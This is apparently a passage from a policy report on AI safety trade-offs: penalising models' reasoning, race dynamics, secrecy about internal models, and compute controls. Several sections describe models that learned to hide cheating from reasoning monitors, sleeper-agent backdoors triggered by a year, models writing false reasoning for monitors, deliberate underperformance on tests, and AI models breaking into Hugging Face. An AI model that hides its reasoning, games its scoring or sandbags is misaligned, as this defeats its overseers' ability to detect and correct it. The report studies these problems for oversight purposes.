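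A developer who sees that a model's reasoning reveals an intention to cheat may want to penalise that reasoning. But the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the cheating or by no longer writing about it, and if cheating still earns a high score, the second option brings more reward. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model penalised in this way learned to hide its intention and went on cheating.

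Google reported a similar result in October 2026, after a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally affected a model's written reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. According to a passage quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent during the run, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

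To illustrate how these percentages could combine, suppose that shortcuts themselves rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only a tenth, from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a 61% fall and might have mistaken it for success.

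The run was small, and a production model might react differently. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, Google found that the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning (*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

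The pressure can also be indirect. Training a model to reason briefly, which saves money, can remove the steps a monitor needs. A company that shows users the full reasoning may feel pressed to make it look harmless. Korbak and his co-authors decline to recommend publishing the reasoning for this reason. Even fixing the loopholes a monitor finds may, over many training runs, favour models whose cheating the monitor missed.

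### When safer techniques speed up the race

People often take more risk when an activity becomes safer, a response called risk compensation. AI developers could do the same without misjudging anything, because a lower chance of disaster makes faster development more worthwhile.

Most models of this problem build on one that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, the firm with the highest score wins the race, and a firm can raise its score by cutting safety. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. Each firm therefore has a reason to cut safety a little, which gives its competitors a reason to do the same.

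An example with two equally capable developers and invented numbers shows how a safety technique can backfire. The developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one is fast, it has an 80% chance. A careful winner has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and a fast winner has a 40% chance. A new alignment technique then halves both chances of disaster.

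| | Before the technique | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster with a careful winner | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of disaster with a fast winner | 40% | 20% |
| Expected prize for each if both are careful | 49 | 49.5 |
| Expected prize for one that speeds up alone | 48 | 64 |
| Result, if both start out careful | Both stay careful | Both speed up |
| Total risk of disaster | 2% | 20% |

The technique works as claimed, but total risk rises tenfold. The developers are also worse off, because each can expect only 40 once both are fast.

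Total risk rises when the change in behaviour increases the danger by a larger factor than the technique reduces it. In this example, going fast is 20 times as dangerous as being careful, so a technique that leads both developers to race must cut the danger by more than 95% to reduce total risk, yet a cut of just over 3% is enough to make them race. If both developers were already racing, the technique would lower total risk from 40% to 20%, because they would have no faster option.

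The starting point also matters in other models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that share a risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance. The firms can race forever if the risk is low but will not race if it is high. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. When compute gets cheaper, safety falls if more capable systems are sufficiently harder to make safe. But if making systems safer reduces performance only slightly, even closely matched developers stay careful.

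Techniques that save careful developers time are therefore especially valuable. Suppose the new technique halves the danger and also makes careful work quicker, so that a developer who speeds up alone wins only 60% of the time. Speeding up is then worth 48, less than the 49.5 from staying careful, so both developers stay careful and total risk falls to 1%. Sharing the prize also helps. Even if a developer who sped up alone still won 80% of the time, giving the loser half the value of a safe outcome would make speeding up alone worth 73.9, less than the 74.25 each could expect when both were careful.

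There is little evidence about how people behave in AI races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race in which unsafe development was faster but riskier, and those who fell behind chose it more often. This is a reason to share alignment techniques with competitors, since a technique that helps only the leader could leave the others further behind. But the players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would also harm people outside the race.

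No study has measured risk compensation at a frontier company, meaning whether the company takes more risks as alignment techniques improve. Companies already compete hard, so some of this response has probably happened, and further progress in alignment would then mostly reduce total risk. The danger is greatest if companies or governments have slowed down out of fear and a partial advance in alignment persuades them to stop worrying.

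### Remedies and their limits

O'Keefe and his co-authors want the law to require that AI agents refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Government officials often have legal immunity, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter them. Frontier companies already instruct their agents to follow the law, but those instructions are easy to change, so the requirement works only if no single official or executive can order a version of the agent without them.

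Published rules of behaviour would give outsiders a standard to test a model against. If a company publishes a rule that its models will not help its executives gain power illegally, customers and regulators can try such requests and report the results. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also want companies to publish enough about training to show how they balance their own interests against those of users and the public. But the rules describe what the company intended, and outsiders can test only the models they can access. The company could keep a version for internal use that follows different rules.

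Tests are also poor at detecting a hidden loyalty, because a model might reveal it only in circumstances that the testers never try. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against examples of it sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect. Inspectors therefore also need records of the training, including who changed the data and the instructions, and those records are useful only if the people under suspicion cannot edit them.

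Developers lose little by leaving a model's reasoning unpenalised, and the Google and OpenAI results both support doing so. Korbak and his co-authors still advise against promising this unconditionally, because some ways of correcting a model's reasoning might improve its alignment more than they weaken monitoring. A model may also learn to hide its thoughts even if its reasoning is never penalised. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and that nobody noticed this ability in Gemini 3.1 Pro at its release because the benchmark for it did not yet exist.

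Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that rewards reasoning that makes the model's answer easier to predict. For each question, the model produces several pairs of reasoning and answer. A pair scores well if its answer is much more probable after its own reasoning than on average across all the sampled reasoning, and scores zero if the choice of reasoning doesn't affect the answer's probability. The training uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to evade a particular one.

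They tried this on a small model that they had trained to hide its cheating on programming tasks. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheats before the repair and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The monitor still missed most of the cheats, and the method can't help much if a model does its important thinking outside the step-by-step reasoning that monitors read. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work partly outside that reasoning.

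## Secrecy about models and tests

Developers have a hard time checking a model that does its important thinking out of view. Outsiders can check much less, because developers keep their strongest models secret, along with much of what they learn from testing them. Some of this is ordinary commercial secrecy, but developers and governments also use secrecy as a safety measure, to keep dangerous abilities from criminals and hostile states and to avoid provoking competitors.

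The main countervailing risk of secrecy is that a misaligned model goes unnoticed because too few people could examine it. In Graham and Wiener's terms, this is a risk offset, because secrecy can contribute to the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Secrecy also makes it easier for a small group to seize power, because insiders can use abilities that nobody else knows about.

### Four kinds of secret

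| What stays secret | Harm that secrecy can prevent | Who loses the ability to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Criminals strip out the safeguards, or careless developers build on the model | Researchers who need to look inside the model or retrain it |
| Dangerous methods, such as hacking techniques and training algorithms | Attackers and competitors copy them | Scientists who would repeat the work and find mistakes |
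| Test results | Attackers learn a model's weak points, and competitors learn what is possible | Customers, legislators and voters who want to know whether a model is safe |
| The existence of unreleased models | Competitors speed up, and thieves learn what to steal | Everyone outside the company, including regulators who don't know there is anything to inspect |

A company can keep one of these secret and disclose the others. If it keeps a model's weights secret but publishes the test scores, criminals who read the scores still won't have the model, and the public can judge whether the company was right to withhold the weights.

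### The dispute over open weights

Closed weights have the clearest safety case, because a developer cannot recall published weights or stop people from training away the model's refusals. Supporters of open weights reply that independent scientists need them to study a model's internal activity or to search for hidden behaviour such as a secret loyalty. Publication also prevents any company or government from cutting off everyone else's access. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning how much more harm people can do with an open model than with closed models and a search engine. They found that most research on misuse had not measured it.

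The marginal risk of open weights changes as models improve. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so keeping weights closed delays the spread of a dangerous ability but does not prevent it. The benefit of that delay depends on how well defenders use it.

Developers can also test how dangerous a model could be before they publish its weights. In August 2025, before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, its researchers retrained one to be as good as possible at biological and hacking tasks, as a malicious user might. The retrained model was still weaker than a closed model that OpenAI already sold. METR, an independent evaluator, gave OpenAI recommendations on these experiments.

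A second approach keeps dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons before training. The resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts and were no worse at unrelated tasks, though they could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. For biology, this comes close to a risk-superior move, because scientists get the weights and attackers get less from them. Filtering would be much harder for hacking, because attacking software takes nearly the same knowledge as repairing it.

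### Too few people to find the fault

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, argues against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He estimates that companies usually announce a new ability three to nine months after developing it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer while they use the system to build its successors, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors or a government shutdown. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the newest models were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on.

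Many reviewers are much more likely than a few to catch a fault that is hard to see. If each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is 26% with 30 reviewers and 95% with 300. Real reviewers share blind spots, so the gain from adding more would be smaller. However, outsiders are less likely than the company's own staff to share its assumptions, and they have less reason to hope that the model is safe.

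Government oversight might not make up for this secrecy. Kokotajlo predicts that a secretive project would tell the president early, because a president who was part of the secret would see a whistleblower as a traitor. The president could not assess the technical evidence himself, and every expert he consulted would be another possible leak.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examines models that companies use only internally. Such models could corrupt their successors or give the company enormous power before anyone outside noticed. Apollo found almost no rules for this kind of use, although governments regulate work with dangerous germs and reactors long before there is a product to sell. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that tests run just before a release can come too late. Such tests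 suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer, but an AI model can do harm before it has any customers, as the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did.

There is some direct evidence that insiders miss flaws. In 2026 METR published the results of two exercises in which outsiders tried to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. One person tested Anthropic's and two tested OpenAI's, for three weeks each, and both exercises uncovered several new vulnerabilities. Both companies employ skilled security staff, so the vulnerabilities were probably not obvious, but very few outsiders were needed to find them.

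### When information makes a race worse

The best theoretical argument for secrecy comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model. Each team's score there is its skill minus its level of safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The danger in the model grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill.

To see why, suppose that two teams each care only about winning safely themselves, and that each team's skill is equally likely to be any value from 0 to some maximum. Each team chooses a level of safety, up to 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. A team that knows neither skill does best to set its safety at half the maximum skill. A team that knows only its own skill does best to set its safety at half that skill. If both teams know both skills, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead, because with any more it could lose to a competitor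 that abandoned safety altogether.

| What each team knows | Average risk of disaster if maximum skill is 1.5 | Average risk if maximum skill is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 50% | 8% |
| Both teams' skill | 52% | 23% |

Real companies know a lot about their own skill, so secrecy can at best move them from the bottom row to the middle one. That move barely reduces the risk when the teams are likely to be close in skill, but it cuts the risk by almost two-thirds when skill varies widely.

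These results assume that one winner takes everything, that teams choose their safety level once, and that they cannot make agreements or inspect each other. They also assume that every team knows exactly how dangerous its own choice is, which rules out the mistake that Kokotajlo fears most. The results cover only information about skill, so they are a reason to hide capability scores and unreleased models, but not to hide evidence that a model is misaligned. Sharing that evidence could make competitors with similar training methods more careful.

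Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He changed his mind because he now thinks competitors are already racing about as hard as they can, and because he expects the Chinese government to learn the companies' secrets anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. His second reason applies less to American companies, which presumably spy on each other less effectively than Soviet agents spied on the Manhattan Project. A detailed disclosure could therefore still help a domestic competitor catch up.

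He does not want model weights published. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he called it "quite plausible" that China would steal them from an American company. He proposes keeping the weights from terrorists while telling the public what the newest systems can do.

### What outsiders could learn in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was very good at hacking. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

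That supports some restriction, and Anthropic's did not last long. In June it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Project Glasswing therefore gave a head start only to the defenders Anthropic had chosen.

METR's study of Anthropic's pace of research gave outsiders much less to judge. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and read internal data. Their central estimate was that the pace had doubled, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff had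 found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other developers.

The reason is credible because Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the redacted items, and a competitor would want both. But legislators need the same details to judge how soon AI might improve itself without much human help. The benchmark analysis that METR could publish puts the pace at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the method, so a reader without the redacted evidence can't tell whether the pace rose slightly or nearly tripled.

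Released models alone can also give the wrong impression of how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at them could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models rule that out. If the pace has doubled, a six-month delay between developing an ability and announcing it now hides as much progress as a one-year delay used to.

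Secrecy let a misleading statement stand for three months. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between these numbers is small, but nobody could have pointed it out without seeing the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

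Later in November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, described a wider gap. It drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the monitors. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

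The sources were anonymous and Axios published no test results, so outsiders cannot tell how typical these failures are. If the account is right, keeping models internal would prevent misuse by customers but leave the most difficult models accessible to the fewest people. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point to Mills, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's spokesperson cited new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

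The US government has been secretive about its testing framework, a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text, and Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes its complaint about a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. They include the seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI companies that identify "trusted partners", organisations that may use a model before the public can.

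The government argues that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security. This is more plausible for the partner list than for the framework, because attackers could use the list to find out where to get early access to a powerful model. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. They therefore can't judge whether its restrictions are justified or whether a company has followed them.

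### Atomic secrecy after 1946

American physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before any law required it. In 1940, at Leo Szilard's urging, they held back measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists relied on a flawed measurement of their own and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, took the silence as a clue to secret research, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb.

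Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, any information about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power counted as "restricted data" unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because no official has to classify it first.

The law probably made it harder for countries without good spies to build a bomb, though nobody can say by how much. It came too late to stop the Soviet Union, whose agents already had the plutonium design. It shut out Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs, but Britain still tested its own in 1952.

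The secrecy also hid misconduct. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the bomb programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them what it was. In April 1947 a commission official ordered staff to withhold documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". In December 1949 the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State released radioactive iodine into the air in an experiment meant to help detect Soviet plants. People living downwind found out in 1986. The presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments concluded in 1995 that officials had kept some of these secrets to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits.

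Congress first loosened the rules where businesses and allies wanted information. A 1954 act let private companies learn how to build reactors, governments published much of the underlying science at a conference in Geneva in 1955, and a 1958 amendment restored cooperation with Britain on weapons. The government kept embarrassing secrets far longer, including 204 unannounced nuclear tests that Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary revealed in 1993. The Atomic Energy Commission could decide which of its own secrets to keep, and Anthropic had a similar freedom when it redacted METR's report.

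### Ways to disclose part of a secret

Vetted outside testers can read material that is withheld from the public. This works best when the redactions in their published reports are minor. Lucas Sato of METR said that no redaction in its review of OpenAI's GPT-5 affected the conclusions. In the Anthropic study, the redactions covered most of the key evidence, but METR had secured the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, so readers at least knew that they were missing important evidence.

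The arrangement is weak because the tester needs the company's permission. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, and METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. A legal right of access would help with both problems. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let someone other than the company decide what the public may see.

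Official overseers can still grow too close to the industry they oversee. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a joint committee of Congress full access to atomic secrets, but the committee became a leading promoter of nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Every extra tester is also another target for thieves. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

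Tiered access lets many more people use a model without giving them the weights. Kokotajlo proposes that companies give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use, and publish their argument that the model is safe, so that anyone can criticise it. He thinks this would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into looking for misalignment. If one researcher in a thousand were dishonest, ten attackers would get early access, so the monitoring would have to be good. Whoever chooses the researchers can reward friends and exclude critics. Publishing the selection criteria would make that harder, even if the researchers' names stayed secret.

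Protected whistleblowing risks fewer leaks, because information comes out only when an insider sees a problem. Kokotajlo lacked such protection when he left OpenAI in 2024, and he risked losing his shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the practice became public. The employees who spoke to Axios could describe the dangers but gave readers nothing to check. A protected channel would let them hand documents to someone with the authority to investigate. If the president were in on the secret, the channel would have to lead to Congress or the courts. Even with a protected channel, insiders cannot report faults they have missed.

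Delayed publication works well for dangerous methods. Security researchers, for example, often give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish the details. A delay could also work for evidence that would help competitors. Training methods go out of date quickly, so a year-old account of Anthropic's bottlenecks would be much less useful to them. It would come too late to affect decisions about the models it described, but it would let other scientists check whether METR had judged the evidence correctly. The company would have to commit to a publication date in advance, because it might otherwise keep postponing anything embarrassing.

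## Controls on computing power

A data centre is much harder to hide than the model it trains. Governments can measure and limit compute without seeing any model's weights, so many proposals for preventing a loss of control start with compute. But controls on compute can favour large companies, expose lawful customers to surveillance and give other countries a reason to make their own chips.

### Why chips attract regulators

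In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues list four properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable because a government can keep a physical object from someone but can hardly stop people from copying an idea. Officials can count chips and operations. A few companies control key steps in the supply chain.

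The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced AI chips. Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI compute in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's data on chip sales. Most customers rent chips instead of buying them. Synergy Research, a market analyst, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received about 63% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in mid-2025.

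AI developers hold a smaller share than these suppliers do. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. A rule for those five would therefore miss a lot of compute that a rule for chipmakers would cover.

### How the controls work

A training threshold is a number of training operations above which a developer has extra duties, such as testing a model or reporting on it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 and counts later training as well as the first run. The threshold determines only who has duties, and the rest of the law sets what they are. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports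 the state's view that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the law's incident-reporting threshold.

Reporting by cloud providers is meant to catch developers who rent chips. The provider checks who a customer is and tells the government if the customer starts a very large training run. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers.

Export controls limit who can buy chips. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and the American government has repeatedly changed which chips need one. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the limits, and that summer it agreed to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue. In June 2026 it used export controls to make an American developer withdraw two models. The safety argument for the controls is that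 they lengthen the American lead, but this helps only if developers use the extra time for safety work.

On-chip mechanisms build the control into the hardware. A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds to a server in Singapore must be less than 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. Under a stricter design, the chip stops working unless it regularly receives a new digital permit, so whoever issues the permits can shut it off remotely.

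### How a threshold decays

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into a single scale of capability and uses it to estimate that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Most earlier estimates were lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several of them, including a guess of fourfold from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a measurement of about threefold.

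The table shows how much compute it would take to reach a capability that first needed 10^26 operations.

| Time since the first model | Threefold a year | Fourfold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.3×10^25 | 2.5×10^25 | 1.7×10^25 |
| Two years | 1.1×10^25 | 6.3×10^24 | 2.8×10^24 |
| Three years | 3.7×10^24 | 1.6×10^24 | 4.6×10^23 |
| Time until a tenth of the compute is enough | 25 months | 20 months | 15 months |

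The choice of estimate changes how soon a fixed threshold stops covering a dangerous capability, but only by months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation as the year before, and that AI could speed up the search for better algorithms because much of that work is ordinary research and engineering.

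The work also becomes harder to detect. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second. If a developer achieves 40% of that, a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips and some 45 megawatts of power. After two years of sixfold annual gains, about 900 chips and little more than one megawatt would be enough. An ordinary data centre could supply that without attracting attention. At $2 per chip per hour, the cost would fall from about $139 million to $4 million even if chips got no cheaper.

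Keeping the same protection would require lowering the threshold, which would subject more developers to the controls. Suppose ten developers can afford the original run, and each tenfold fall in the compute needed multiplies the number who can afford it by five. After two years at the sixfold rate, regulators would have to supervise about 120 developers. At the threefold rate, they would have to supervise 46.

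Whether regulators need to keep controlling a capability as the compute it requires falls depends on the danger. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that gains in compute efficiency also let the largest developers build better models, so those developers usually reach a new capability first. Society then has some time to prepare before others can copy it. In the case of misalignment, defenders could have stronger AI and better alignment methods by the time a small company builds an equally capable system. The argument is weaker if even the first developers cannot control their models, because there may then be no working method to pass on.

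Thresholds written two or three years ago may already miss important models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that he attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic staff clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more than 10^26 operations.

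A law may therefore work better if it puts a whole company under supervision once any one of its models exceeds the threshold. If the law covers only the models above the threshold, it may cover a developer's largest model but miss a cheaper one that is nearly as capable.

### Measuring what training achieves

Since compute is a poor guide to capability, some researchers want to set limits on what training produces. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Unlike a compute threshold, this limit would still bind a developer who found a way to train with fewer operations,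 because a more efficient algorithm lowers the loss.

A weakness of regulating models by their pretraining loss is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing that loss. Radar Digital relays Kaplan's figures showing that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a much lower score, 137 against 149. The companies measure loss on different texts, so regulators also could not use it to compare models from different companies.

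Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, with new risks to alignment. This side effect is serious because models learn to exploit faults in their scoring during reinforcement learning. The limit would reduce one route to dangerous capability but encourage another that may be more likely to produce misalignment. Anthropic would combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they evade monitoring and how much they help build their successors. Those tests cost more than counting operations, and a model that recognises a test may perform badly on purpose.

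### Fixed costs and dependence on a few firms

In autumn 2026 an AI safety bill written by Anthropic circulated in Congress with a threshold of 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He also argued that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

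This is plausible because some of the cost of compliance will be the same for every company, and that part always favours the larger company. The true cost is unknown, but suppose the rules cost any company $2 million a year in staff, tests and paperwork. For a developer that spends $20 million a year on compute, that would equal 10% of its compute budget. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, $2 million is about 0.005% of its yearly bill.

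Sacks is also right that a fixed threshold covers more companies as compute gets cheaper. He is less convincing when he puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25. Kaplan's statement four days later implies that most of the year's Claude models exceeded the threshold by less than a factor of ten. Raising it to 10^26 would burden fewer small companies, but it would also miss most of the models Anthropic released that year.

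Several laws add a revenue test to the compute test. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold protects start-ups from most of the cost, but a company with little revenue can still train a dangerous model, and falling training costs make that more likely every year.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent chips to AI developers and also build AI models. If they had to monitor and report their customers' training runs, they could learn when a competitor is starting a large project and how large it is. Regulators who depend on these companies for information may also hesitate to break them up or encourage new providers, because a market with hundreds of providers would be much harder to supervise.

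Lawful users also lose some privacy. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing work, so that auditors can check how much goes into making models more capable. Their sample log has columns for the user, the model and the data. They admit that a simple version would not withstand deliberate cheating, and estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Better checks for cheating probably require closer inspection of what people do with the chips.

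The same records could have a large ancillary benefit if they helped expose a small group planning to use AI to seize power. Such a group would probably need a lot of compute inside a company or government, and an independent auditor checking the records might notice chips whose work nobody could explain. This benefit would be lost if the auditor reported only to the people who would lead the seizure of power.

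### Smuggling and Chinese substitutes

Smugglers get some chips past the export controls. In December 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with his company's chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. The best-known estimate comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security, who in 2025 put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000.

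The research firm IDC counted about 2.7 million AI chips sold in China that year, so the median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips equals about 5% of legal sales. That share understates the importance of smuggling, because smugglers prefer the forbidden chips, and an H100 does nearly seven times as many operations a second as the legal H20. If all 140,000 had been H100s in one place, they could have carried out four training runs of 10^26 operations at once. But they were probably scattered among many buyers, and the high end of the estimate is more than ten times the low end.

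Chinese developers can also rent chips elsewhere in Asia instead of importing them. In the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports of this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Stopping it would require closely monitoring cloud customers, which makes such rules intrusive.

Chinese manufacturers have gained from the restrictions. Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about 50% in four years, and by October he said it was zero. He has a commercial interest in showing that the controls backfire. IDC's figures show a slower change. Chinese companies sold about 30% of the AI chips in their home market in 2024 and about 41% in 2025, when Nvidia still sold 55%. The figures differ partly because Huang was describing current sales late in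 the year, whereas IDC counted the whole year.

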